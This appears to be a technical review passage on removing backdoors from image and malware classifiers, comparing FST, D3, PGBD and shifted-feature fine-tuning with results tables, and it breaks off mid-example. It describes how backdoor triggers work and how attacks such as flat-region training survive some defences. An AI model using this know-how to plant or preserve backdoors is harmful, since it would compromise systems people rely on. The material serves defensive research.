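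At poisoning rates of 10% and above (5% for LC), linear probing reduced ASR to below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At lower rates, both linear probing and plain fine-tuning mostly failed. With 1% of the data poisoned, ASR for BadNets was still 100% after linear probing and 99.83% after plain fine-tuning.

Min and colleagues found a likely reason in t-SNE plots of networks with a Blended backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a cluster apart from the clean images of the target class, but at 1% the two groups were mixed together. Retraining the final layer cannot undo this mixing, because the layer's only input is the image's features. If a stop sign with a sticker and a clean speed-limit sign have the same feature vector, any final layer gives them the same scores, so a layer that recognises the speed-limit sign must misread the stop sign.

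Separate clusters make it possible to repair the final layer, but they do not guarantee it. Clean images contain no information about which class a separate triggered cluster belongs to, so the class the retrained layer assigns to it depends partly on chance. The evidence at 10% is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning left most of a Blended backdoor in place at that rate. Min and colleagues tried several learning rates for each repair, and such training settings may explain the disagreement.

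### Two preliminary fixes

If tangled features are the problem, a repair should work better when it forces the features to move. Min and colleagues tested this with two variants of fine-tuning that replace the final layer's weights with random ones. Feature-extractor tuning then freezes the random layer and trains only the layers before it, while fine-tuning with a re-initialised classifier trains the whole network. The averages below, in percent, cover the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

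| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68 | 89.94 |
| Linear probing | 94.35 | 90.91 |
| Feature-extractor tuning | 91.81 | 15.11 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.61 | 74.36 |
| Fine-tuning with re-initialised classifier | 93.64 | 52.60 |

Min and colleagues state that, compared with the earlier repairs, ASR dropped by an average of 77.70% with feature-extractor tuning and 35.61% with the re-initialised classifier. Their own averages show smaller drops of 75.80 points relative to linear probing and 21.76 points relative to plain fine-tuning. By either count, feature-extractor tuning removed far more of the backdoor, but it was not reliable because ASR for LC at a 1% poisoning rate was still 64.97%.

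The gradient that reaches the features helps to explain both results. For an image with feature vector φ, cross-entropy gives

∂L/∂φ = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) w_c,

where w_c is the final layer's weight vector for class c, and p_c and y_c are the predicted probabilities and correct labels, as before. In the original network, the factor (p_c − y_c) is close to zero on clean images. With a random final layer and ten classes, p_c starts near 0.1, and the factor for the correct class is about −0.9. The features receive a strong push.

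If the random layer is frozen, training can reduce the loss only by moving the features of each class towards that class's new weight vector. If the layer can change, its weights can move towards the old features instead, so the features need to move much less. This is consistent with the t-SNE plot for the re-initialised classifier, where triggered images were still mixed with clean images of the target class. However, the frozen layer's random weight vectors may separate similar classes poorly, and clean accuracy was almost three points lower than in the original network.

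### The FST loss

FST lets the final layer learn but penalises a return to its original weights. It solves

minimise over θ and w: L_CE(θ, w) + α⟨w, w_ori⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖.

Here θ stands for the weights of the layers that compute features, w for those of the final layer, and w_ori for the final layer's original weights. L_CE is the cross-entropy on clean data. The inner product ⟨w, w_ori⟩ multiplies each new weight by the original weight in the same position and sums the products. α is the separation weight.

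FST starts training with random values for w and the original values for θ. After each gradient descent step, it rescales w to have the same norm as w_ori.

Without the norm constraint, training could keep lowering the penalty just by lengthening w. In Min and colleagues' tests, the constraint also made training more stable and raised accuracy in fewer epochs. They use the original layer's norm simply to avoid tuning another value.

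When w and w_ori have equal norms, lowering their inner product by 1 raises the squared distance between them by 2. The penalty equals α‖w_ori‖² times the cosine similarity between w and w_ori. The same α therefore penalises similarity more strongly in a layer with large weights than in one with small weights, which makes values of α hard to compare between networks.

The random start matters because the penalty alone cannot move w away from w_ori. If w = w_ori, a gradient step of size η on the penalty gives (1 − ηα)w_ori, which rescaling turns back into w_ori. Random weights start far from w_ori. For a layer with 512 features and ten classes, and so 5,120 weights, the cosine between random weights and the original ones is typically only 0.01 or 0.02 in absolute value.

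### How a changed classifier moves the features

FST's penalty uses the final layer's weights in place of features. Min and colleagues would have preferred to push triggered features away from clean ones directly, but a defender without the trigger cannot compute the triggered features. The weights serve as a substitute because clean images must have features that fit them.

Suppose a network has two classes and two features. The original weight vectors are (1, 0) for "stop" and (0, 1) for "speed limit". A clean stop sign has the feature vector (3, 0), so its logits are 3 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit". The attacker's yellow sticker adds (−2, 3) to this vector, giving (1, 3), so the network classifies the sign as "speed limit".

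Now suppose training exchanges the two weight vectors. Their inner product with the originals falls from 2 to 0, and the norm stays the same. If the features did not change, the clean stop sign would score 0 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit". To keep the clean loss low, training has to move the sign's feature vector to about (0, 3). Keeping that loss low does not require a matching change in the sticker's effect. If the sticker still adds (−2, 3), the stickered sign has features (−2, 6) and logits of 6 for "stop" and −2 for "speed limit", so the backdoor no longer works.

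But the earlier layers could also swap the two features for every input. The sticker would then add (3, −2), which would move the stickered sign to (3, 1), and the network would again classify it as "speed limit". The penalty and the clean loss would be just as low as before. This is the same weakness as when all the features rotate together with the classifier, and FST has no term that prevents it.

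There is some evidence that networks can satisfy the penalty without changing their features much. When Min and colleagues applied it only to the last of the linear layers in VGG19-BN's classifier, the backdoor survived. The layer just before it probably adjusted its outputs to suit the new weights, so the earlier features hardly had to change. Applying the penalty to every linear layer of the classifier reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 considerably, to 6.18%, but this was still well above the results for ResNet-18.

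### What FST achieved

Min and colleagues tested FST mainly at poisoning rates of 5% and below. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with clean data equal to 2% of the training set, and a pretrained Swin Transformer for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with clean data equal to 5% of it. The table gives their averages in percent. "New classifier" means fine-tuning with a re-initialised classifier and no penalty.

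| Dataset | ASR before | ASR, new classifier | ASR, FST | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, new classifier | Clean accuracy, FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.81 | 43.90 | 0.52 | 94.06 | 93.43 | 93.07 |
| GTSRB | 82.13 | 67.04 | 0.41 | 97.40 | 97.29 | 96.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 85.44 | 80.25 | 80.01 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.41 | 1.90 | 0.19 | 85.22 | 80.38 | 79.67 |

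The comparison with the new classifier shows the effect of the penalty. On GTSRB, the penalty produced most of the repair and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. On CIFAR-10, it produced about half of the repair and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. On the two larger datasets, the new classifier had already removed nearly all of the backdoor. The penalty had little influence there because the separation weight α was only 0.001, compared with 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for GTSRB. Clean accuracy on these datasets fell by 4.8 to 5.6 points with or without the penalty.

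The penalty also kept the backdoor from coming back during training. On GTSRB, ASR stayed low with FST but rose again over the epochs with both preliminary fixes, which suggests that the network was recovering its old features. FT-SAM, which has no separation term, left an average ASR of 22.09% on CIFAR-10, although Min and colleagues tested their own simplified version of it because the original code was not yet public.

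Min and colleagues varied the penalty strength α for BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates of 5% and 1%. As α rose from 0 to 0.1, ASR quickly fell below 5%. Larger values kept it below 4% and reduced clean accuracy by less than 1.5 points. With only 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, FST still achieved an overall ASR below 2%.

None of these results includes triggered accuracy. The t-SNE plots after FST show triggered images well separated from clean images of the target class, which fits the low ASR. But this separation does not prove that the network now assigns the triggered images to their source classes.

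### FST on malware classifiers

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, tested FST on networks that classify software as malicious or benign. The attacker wants malware with a trigger to pass as benign, and the trigger is a set of feature values instead of a picture. The researchers did not develop FST, but they had a stake in the comparison because they were proposing a competing defence.

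FST had no effect in tests on EMBER, a collection of features from Windows programs. At all four poisoning rates between 0.5% and 5%, ASR was at least 98.79% before the repair and at least 99.59% after it. ASR is a poor measure of the backdoor here because the attacker builds the trigger from feature values that already suggest benign software. Even a network that had never been trained on poisoned data had an ASR of 70.19%. Moving the weights away from their backdoored values does not push the network to drop an association that it also learns from ordinary data.

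AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, is a fairer test because an unpoisoned network had an ASR of only 0.01%. The attack protects a single family of malware. Before repair, ASR ranged from about 80% to 100%. The table shows the percentage ASR after FST for clean sets of three sizes, given as shares of the training data.

| Poisoning rate | 1% clean set | 5% clean set | 10% clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
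| 0.5% | 51.98 | 91.09 | 81.12 |
| 1% | 88.37 | 99.93 | 98.76 |
| 2% | 69.45 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 100.00 | 95.72 | 1.90 |

FST removed the backdoor in only three of these twelve cases and failed at the low poisoning rates for which Min and colleagues designed it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that results vary with the mixture of malware families in the clean set, because some clean samples resemble the trigger and help the network retain the backdoor.

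The type of network may be another reason. The malware classifiers consist entirely of fully connected layers, and Nguyen and colleagues treat only the last one as the classifier. FST also failed on VGG19-BN when its penalty covered only the last of several such layers. A penalty on all of them might have done better on AndroZoo, but the study does not settle this. The study's own defence identifies neurons that seem to carry the backdoor and reverses their gradients in every other round of training. With a 10% clean set, this kept the ASR on AndroZoo to at most 13.26% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

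### The path that fine-tuning takes

D3 uses a loss similar to FST's, but the reasoning behind it is based on a diagnosis about weights rather than features. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) distinguish the clean loss, measured on clean images with their correct labels, from the backdoor loss, measured on triggered images labelled with the target class. The backdoor works while the backdoor loss is low, so a good repair needs a low clean loss and a high backdoor loss. Plain fine-tuning acts only on the clean loss.

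To see what happens to the backdoor loss, Wei and colleagues took the original weights θ_init and the weights θ_ft after plain fine-tuning, and drew a straight line through them:

θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init).

The original network is at t = 0 and the fine-tuned one at t = 1. Values of t above 1 move the weights further in the same direction. For instance, if fine-tuning changed one weight from 0.40 to 0.44, its value at t = 1.5 is 0.46. Wei and colleagues measured both losses from t = 0 to t = 2 for BadNets, WaNet, SSBA and Input-aware, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. They fine-tuned on all the clean samples they had, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

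Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Just beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and ASR dropped, while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

Wei and colleagues support this with a second-order approximation. They assume that the original weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss L_b, so that its gradient there is zero. Writing δ for θ_ft − θ_init and H for the matrix of second derivatives of L_b at θ_init, they obtain

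L_b(θ_t) − L_b(θ_init) ≈ (t²/2) δᵀHδ.

The quantity δᵀHδ measures how strongly the backdoor loss curves upwards along the line. It cannot be negative at a minimum, and the approximate increase in loss at t = 2 is four times that at t = 1.

This argument is weaker evidence than the measurements. The curvature can be zero in some directions, and moving the weights in those directions need not raise the backdoor loss, however far they move. The same reasoning would also apply to the clean loss, which the attacker minimised as well. The clean loss stays low along this particular line because the line's direction came from fine-tuning on clean data. A defence therefore has to move the weights far from the original model in directions that also keep the clean loss low.

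An attacker can exploit curvature by training the backdoored network into a flat region, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. When Wei and colleagues tried this with the Blended attack at the strongest of three settings, ASR was 82.17% after plain fine-tuning and 91.93% after FT-SAM, but only 2.74% after D3. At the weakest setting, ASR after D3 was 0.14%, so a flatter region made the backdoor somewhat harder to remove.

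### Maximising distance under a limit on clean loss

D3 turns the observation about the path into a constrained problem:

maximise d(θ, θ_init) subject to L_clean(θ) ≤ ε.

The weights should move as far as possible from their original values while the clean loss stays at or below a limit ε. Wei and colleagues make three changes so they can solve this problem in practice.

The first concerns which weights count towards the distance. If every weight moves far, the network can overfit the small clean set and lose what it learned from the full training data. D3 therefore measures distance only for a selected set of weights θ_s, by default those of the linear layers, though all the other weights can still change.

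D3 also keeps the norm of θ_s at its original value by rescaling the selected weights after each training step, as in FST. Without this constraint, training could produce a large distance by multiplying all the weights of a final layer by 3, for example, which would normally leave the highest logit, and so the prediction, unchanged.

Finally, D3 replaces the strict limit with a penalty, because enforcing the limit exactly would mean repeatedly checking the loss on the whole clean set. The result is

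minimise −‖θ_s − θ_init,s‖_F + ρ · max(0, L_clean(θ) − ε).

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If two weights change by 3 and 4 and the others stay the same, the distance is 5. Wei and colleagues write λ for the penalty weight ρ, but it multiplies the clean loss rather than the separation term. Dividing the whole expression by ρ gives the separation term a weight of 1/ρ, so a larger ρ means weaker separation.

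The default penalty weight is ρ = 10, and the default limit on the clean loss is ε = 0.1. A cross-entropy of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.905 for the correct class. While the clean loss is below 0.1, only the distance term acts. Above 0.1, the penalty also acts to reduce the loss, but it does not guarantee that the loss returns to the limit. Moving the selected weights by one unit increases the distance by at most one. If that movement raises the clean loss by less than 0.1, a penalty weight of 10 is too small to offset the increase in distance, and training can settle above the limit.

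D3 starts from the original weights and does not need a random classifier. The distance is zero at the start, so the clean loss has to move the weights first. The distance term then pushes at full strength, because the gradient of an unsquared distance has length 1 however small the distance is. FST's inner product would provide almost no push this close to the original weights.

The supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* describes FST as a special case of D3, with ε set to zero, the linear weights selected, and the negative inner product as the measure of distance. FST's α corresponds to 1/ρ, so its value of 0.2 for CIFAR-10 is equivalent to a penalty weight of 5. Only the losses are equivalent, since D3 has no counterpart to FST's random start.

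### What D3 achieved

Wei and colleagues tested D3 on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18 network, a poisoning rate of 10% and a clean set of 5%. The LF attack uses a smooth, low-frequency trigger. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, D3 | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 91.32 | 89.96 | 90.77 |
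| Blended | 99.92 | 96.11 | 0.22 | 93.47 | 92.78 | 92.29 |
| WaNet | 89.73 | 17.10 | 0.04 | 91.25 | 93.48 | 93.31 |
| LF | 99.28 | 78.44 | 1.31 | 93.19 | 92.37 | 92.37 |
| Input-aware | 98.26 | 1.72 | 0.06 | 90.67 | 93.12 | 92.96 |

In these tests, D3 lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point compared with plain fine-tuning. The Blended row is further evidence that plain fine-tuning is unreliable even at a poisoning rate of 10%. D3 also worked at the low rates that concerned Min and colleagues. With 1% of the data poisoned, ASR after D3 was 0.68% for BadNets, 0.24% for Blended and 1.28% for LF. The experiments compare D3 with eight other defences, but not with FST.

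The clean data can be synthetic. With 2,500 images from a generative model, ASR was 1.11% for BadNets and 0.20% for Blended, and clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of the result with real data.

Results on other networks were less consistent. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* reports that D3 had an average ASR of 2.98% on CIFAR-10 with VGG19-BN, and 6.25% for Blended. FT-SAM had a higher average ASR of 9.71%, but its clean accuracy was 90.77%, compared with 88.01% for D3. With a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, D3 reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the attack, even though the clean set was twice as large.

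The supplement also reports tests on PreAct-ResNet18 that measured the weight distance at ten different layers, one at a time. D3 removed the backdoor with every layer, but the last three preserved clean accuracy best. The middle layers preserved it worst, possibly because they extract features needed to classify clean images.

One test by Wei and colleagues comes close to measuring triggered accuracy, which they do not report directly. They used untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as a success, and measured the share of originally correct images that the network misclassified once the trigger was added. D3 reduced this share from above 95% to below 2% in all four cases, so in those cases nearly all the triggered images had returned to their source classes. A t-SNE plot for an ordinary BadNets attack also shows triggered images back in their original clusters.

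### Limiting clean loss instead of distance

Other separation methods stop moving the model away from the original at a chosen distance, as *Perturb and Recover* does with its threshold on the movement of embeddings. The defender then has to know what distance is enough, which depends on the network, the size of its weights or features, and the attack. A distance that breaks one backdoor may leave another intact, and it may reduce accuracy greatly or not at all.

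With D3, the defender sets a limit on clean loss, and training determines how far the weights move from the original model. This limit is easier to choose than a distance threshold because its meaning doesn't depend on the network and the defender can measure clean loss without a trigger. But D3 can't detect when the backdoor is gone. It keeps pushing the weights away as long as the clean loss is below the limit, so removing an easy backdoor can reduce accuracy as much as removing a difficult one. A distance threshold would end the push once the weights had moved that far.

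The limit on the loss also protects accuracy less reliably when the clean set is small, because a network can fit a few hundred images well enough to keep their loss below ε while its accuracy on new images falls. Wei and colleagues found that clean accuracy declined as they reduced the clean set from 10% to 1% of the training data, although ASR remained low.

In their tests, the exact limit mattered less than the penalty weight. The following averages, in percent, cover BadNets, Blended and WaNet on CIFAR-10.

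| Penalty weight ρ | Limit ε | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 92.29 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 92.12 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 91.88 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90.02 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 92.40 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 92.49 | 9.40 |

Cross-entropy is never negative, so with ε = 0 the hinge has no effect and D3 becomes ordinary fine-tuning plus a separation term with a weight of 0.1. This version removed almost all of the backdoor. Setting ε above zero improved the result slightly but lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a point. Quadrupling ρ restored much of the backdoor's effect.

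*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* states that a smaller ρ and a larger ε strengthen the defence but reduce clean accuracy. It recommends an ε between 0.1 and 0.5, and a ρ between 1 and 10 for simple tasks with strong networks or between 10 and 100 for complex tasks with weaker ones.

These ranges are wide for a defender who has no triggered images and so cannot measure ASR. Clean accuracy is a misleading guide to choosing a setting, because ρ = 40 gave the highest clean accuracy in the table but still had an ASR of 23.36% for Blended.

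## Countering movement towards the target class

FST and D3 push a model away from its original weights without estimating how the trigger changes the features. Two defences from 2025 use clean data to estimate this change as a shift in feature space from the source class towards the target class, and train against it. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, ICCV 2025) penalises clean features that lean towards the target class. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) adds the estimated shift to clean features and trains the network to still classify them correctly.

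### Prototypes and the direction to the target class

A class prototype is the average position of a class's clean images in feature space. Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD) takes features from the last convolutional layer, sorts those of each class into three clusters, and averages the three cluster centres. With P_c as the prototype of class c and P_t as that of the target class, the direction to avoid is

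V_c = P_t − P_c.

Each source class has its own direction towards the target class, because source classes lie in different places in feature space. For example, stop signs and warning signs have different directions towards speed-limit signs.

PGBD assumes that the trigger moves features roughly along V_c. Amula and colleagues tested this with real triggered images, which a defender would not have. At the last convolutional layer, V_c aligned closely with the vector from P_c to the prototype of class c's triggered images. The assumption concerns only the direction of movement, so triggered images need not land among those of the target class.

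### The PGBD loss

For a clean image x of class c with feature φ(x), PGBD defines a prototype loss

L_p = ‖φ(x) − P_c‖².

Training does not minimise L_p itself. It uses only the direction of its gradient, in the total loss

L = L_CE + λ cos(∇L_p, V_c),

where L_CE is the cross-entropy on clean images and λ is the separation weight. The gradient of L_p with respect to the feature is 2(φ(x) − P_c), and the factor 2 does not affect a cosine. The separation term is therefore

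cos(φ(x) − P_c, P_t − P_c).

This term is the cosine of the angle between two vectors that start at the prototype of the image's own class, one pointing to the image and the other to the target prototype. It is 1 if the image lies straight towards the target class and −1 if it lies directly opposite. Minimising it turns the features towards the side of their prototype away from the target class. The paper describes ∇L_p as the shift that would bring an image closer to its prototype, but that shift is −∇L_p. The formula is correct as written, because reversing the sign would make the term push features towards the target class.

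The penalty does not depend on the length of the first arrow, so an image very close to its prototype gets the same penalty as a distant one in the same direction. The term does not pull either image back to the prototype, and it has no margin.

A prototype is roughly the mean of its class, so the features of a class cannot all lie on one side of it for long. PGBD recalculates the prototypes every five epochs and sets each one to 0.25 times its old position plus 0.75 times the newly calculated one. The prototypes therefore follow the features, and the term can keep pushing each class away from the target class until the task loss counteracts it or training ends, by default after 35 epochs.

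This loss uses no triggered images, so it affects the trigger only indirectly. Amula and colleagues argue that the gradients of clean images also have a component along V_c, and that penalising movement in this direction strengthens the features that support correct classification. This is plausible when the trigger acts through neurons that clean images also activate. A neuron that is inactive on every clean image receives no gradient from this term or from ordinary fine-tuning.

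An optional step adjusts the direction using DINOv1, a large pretrained vision model. A small linear network maps the prototypes into DINOv1's feature space, PGBD subtracts them there, and a second linear network maps the difference back. On CIFAR-10, averaged over five attacks, this step raised clean accuracy from 77.33% to 87.22% and ASR from 1.54% to 3.02%. The reason for the large gain in clean accuracy is unclear, because two linear maps in a row can only apply a fixed linear transformation to V_c, perhaps with a constant offset. If the second map exactly reversed the first, V_c would not change.

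### Known and unknown target classes

The basic version of PGBD requires knowing the target class, which Amula and colleagues infer with Neural Cleanse, the method that MCLDef uses to reconstruct a trigger in the input image. Their variant NT-PGBD doesn't need this information because it treats each class as the target in turn. It spends three epochs on each class of CIFAR-10, for a total of 30. Each class needs at least one epoch, so CIFAR-100 takes 100 epochs.

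Cycling through the classes also suits all-to-all attacks, which have no single target because the trigger sends each class to the next one. The team tested this on CIFAR-10, giving the basic version the correct target for every class and NT-PGBD no information about the targets. For BadNets, ASR fell from 85.06% to 1.75% with the basic version and to 1.04% with NT-PGBD. An earlier preprint of the paper, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* by A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025, with Amula's surname given as "A"), adds results for the Trojan and Blended triggers. The basic version did better on both, with an ASR of 5.26% for Trojan and 3.56% for Blended, compared with 10.48% and 5.30% for NT-PGBD.

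When an attack has a single target class, the defence can work much less well if that class is unknown. For Trojan on CIFAR-10, the basic version had an ASR of 6.76% and clean accuracy of 83.60%, compared with 19.54% and 73.20% for NT-PGBD. Some of the other published figures for the variants may be unreliable. In the preprint's appendix, three of NT-PGBD's CIFAR-100 results match results for face images to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

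### What PGBD achieved, including against sunglasses and tattoos

The tests covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of celebrity photographs. The attacker poisoned 1% of the training data, or 10% for CIFAR-100, and the defender had clean data equal in size to 5% of the training set.

Amula and colleagues tested triggers that are ordinary objects, using photographs of ten celebrities for each trigger from a public collection of partly covered faces. The sunglasses were real, while Snapchat filters added the tattoo and several kinds of face mask. The sets were small, with about 41 to 53 images per person. The poisoning rate was 5% for the tattoo and 10% for the sunglasses and masks. The table compares PGBD with FT-SAM, with all figures given as percentages.

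| Data | Trigger | ASR before | ASR, FT-SAM | ASR, PGBD | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, FT-SAM | Clean accuracy, PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 88.93 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 92.34 | 92.26 | 90.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trojan | 100.00 | 88.12 | 6.76 | 93.00 | 93.04 | 83.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 92.94 | 49.67 | 4.87 | 93.06 | 93.03 | 86.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sig | 89.04 | 37.50 | 0.31 | 92.90 | 93.17 | 87.18 |
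| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 97.60 | 0.12 | 2.36 | 89.98 | 93.68 | 88.54 |
| Faces | Sunglasses | 86.19 | 25.97 | 4.97 | 93.33 | 89.35 | 71.67 |
| Faces | Tattoo | 72.10 | 9.23 | 2.40 | 78.40 | 92.30 | 86.53 |
| Faces | Mask | 99.69 | 48.19 | 3.33 | 69.23 | 75.90 | 63.46 |

PGBD brought ASR below 7% in every row, which FT-SAM did not, but it often lowered clean accuracy, by more than 21 points for sunglasses. It was less effective at lowering ASR on Tiny-ImageNet, where ASR remained between 14.09% and 21.05% for three attacks and clean accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points.

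The paper's summary score makes these losses look small. It averages the share of clean accuracy the defence keeps and the share of ASR it removes. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that removes the backdoor but halves clean accuracy scores 0.75. PGBD scores 0.86 for sunglasses. The paper claims that PGBD has the best average score for every attack, but its table gives FT-SAM 0.99 and PGBD 0.98 for WaNet.

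According to the preprint, the team also adjusted PGBD's settings to each trigger for the faces, using a λ of 25 instead of the usual 10 for sunglasses, for example. As with D3, a defender without triggered images could not tune the method this way.

An attack that trains the network to keep triggered features close to clean ones provides a further test of the assumption about direction. Against this attack with a BadNets trigger, PGBD reduced ASR from 98.08% to 0.34% without reducing clean accuracy. With a WaNet trigger, it reduced ASR from 93.15% to 0.40%, but clean accuracy dropped from 85.17% to 74.55%.

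### The sweep over the separation weight

The preprint plots clean accuracy and ASR for different values of λ, starting from 0, which is plain fine-tuning. As λ rose, both ASR and clean accuracy fell. Values between 1 and 50 gave acceptable results, and the team used 10, except against the Trojan attack, which required 50.

The preprint advises choosing λ so that the separation term and the classification loss have similar magnitudes, but this is hard to apply. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with λ = 10 the term can vary by 20, whereas a ten-class network that guesses at random has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. A backdoored network's loss on clean images starts far below that. The low learning rate of 0.0001 may limit the damage as much as the task loss does.

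### Estimating the trigger's shift from clean features

Iwahana and colleagues estimate the length of the shift as well as its direction. They start from the trigger-activated change, which is the difference between an image's features with and without the trigger. They work at the layer just before the classifier, where the effects of all earlier layers combine.

For each class k, the method looks for the smallest shift s_k that would make the network assign every clean image to class k. With w_k as the final layer's weight vector for class k, it solves

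minimise ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(φ(x_i) + s_k) ≥ 0

for every clean image x_i and every other class j. Each condition requires the logit of class k to be at least as high as that of class j after the shift. (The conditions leave out the classifier's bias terms, so they match its decisions exactly only if the biases are equal.) For each rival class j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, which reduces the number of conditions to one per rival class. This is a convex problem, and a standard solver finds its one best solution. A solution is certain to exist if the differences w_k − w_j are linearly independent, which requires more features than rival classes.

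The argument for using s_k is that a trigger has to change the classification, but attackers keep it small to avoid notice, from which Iwahana and colleagues infer that the change in the features is also small. This does not follow in general, because a network can turn a faint pattern into a large change in its features. Measurements provide stronger support for using s_k. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the estimated shift correlated strongly, neuron by neuron, with the real trigger-activated change.

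The estimate misses any part of the real shift that leaves the differences between logits unchanged, because the solution is always a weighted sum of the differences w_k − w_j. With ten classes, the solution therefore lies in a space of at most nine dimensions, out of 512 features in a ResNet-18. The missing part doesn't affect the original network's predictions, but it could start to matter once fine-tuning changes the classifier.

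### Finding the target class by the length of the shift

The search produces one shift per class, and the defender has to know which belongs to the target class. Backdoor training tends to bring the target class's decision boundary closer to the images of other classes, so a shorter shift should be enough to reach it. Iwahana and colleagues standardise the lengths,

z_k = (‖s_k‖ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all classes, and select a class whose z_k falls below a threshold.

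This identified the target class for all six attacks on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the target class had values between −2.35 and −2.92, which are extreme because the lowest possible value with ten classes is −3. No other class in a backdoored network was below −0.55. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the target class had values between −4.18 and −6.85.

The threshold was −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and −3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where one class of an unpoisoned network had a value of −2.45 and would have raised a false alarm at −2.0. A defender who has clean networks trained for the same task could use them to calibrate the threshold.

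### Training on shifted clean features

The repair starts from the backdoored network and minimises

L = CE(φ(x), y) + β · CE(φ(x) + s_t, y),

averaged over the clean images. CE(·, y) is the cross-entropy of the final layer's output with the correct label y, s_t is the shift for the target class, and β is the weight of the second part. The first part is ordinary fine-tuning. The second presents the classifier with a simulated triggered feature and asks for the source class.

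Plain fine-tuning leaves the final layer's weights for trigger-only features untouched, because their gradient is zero on clean images. For a shifted image, the gradient for the weight between feature j and class c is

(p_c − y_c) · (φ_j(x) + s_j),

where s_j is the j-th entry of s_t. If s_j is large, the weight gets a gradient even though no clean image activates the feature. The other factor is also large, because at first the network assigns the shifted feature to the wrong class.

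The network can also reduce this loss without weakening the backdoor, because the method computes s_t once and keeps it fixed while the network changes. If training doubled the length of every clean feature, the fixed shift would be half as large relative to the features, but the real trigger's effect might double too. Recomputing the shift during training would probably prevent this.

Iwahana and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% and a clean set of 5%. The table gives results for ResNet-18, in percent, averaged over the six attacks. SAU is an earlier defence that trains the network to resist adversarial perturbations.

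| Dataset | Measure | Before | Shifted features | FT-SAM | SAU | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ASR | 99.71 | 2.43 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 39.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 93.73 | 92.24 | 92.86 | 89.96 | 93.44 |
| GTSRB | ASR | 98.95 | 2.39 | 34.09 | 0.09 | 35.53 |
| GTSRB | Clean accuracy | 94.23 | 93.94 | 94.57 | 92.85 | 89.68 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, average ASR fell from 99.82% to 0.41% and clean accuracy from 62.16% to 58.88%. Unlike FT-SAM and FST, the method worked on both datasets in the table, and it preserved more clean accuracy than SAU, though it was not the best in every column. FST did much worse here than in Min and colleagues' tests, with BadNets ASR still at 100% on both datasets.

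The defence was weakest against BadNets on CIFAR-10, where ASR was 10.88%. ASR there rose with more clean data, from 3.53% with a clean set of 1% to 14.18% with 10%. Too little clean data was a problem on GTSRB, where a 1% set reduced ASR to zero but lowered average clean accuracy to 70.17%.

Raising β lowered both ASR and clean accuracy on all three datasets, but the most useful value varied widely between them. On Tiny-ImageNet, β = 0.1 was enough to bring ASR close to zero, and larger values reduced accuracy considerably. On GTSRB, β had to reach 2.0 to remove the BadNets and Blended backdoors, but accuracy fell only slightly. Iwahana and colleagues chose these values, and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, based on ASR. A defender could instead check how many shifted clean features the network classifies correctly, though this is only as informative as the estimated shift.

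### One stop sign under both losses

Suppose a network has two features, and its final layer has the weight vectors (1, 0) for "stop" and (0, 1) for "speed limit". The defender has two clean stop signs with features (4, 1) and (4, −1), so the stop prototype is (4, 0). The speed-limit prototype is (0, 4). The attacker's sticker adds (−2, 4), which moves the first sign to (2, 5), so the network scores "speed limit" at 5 and "stop" at 2.

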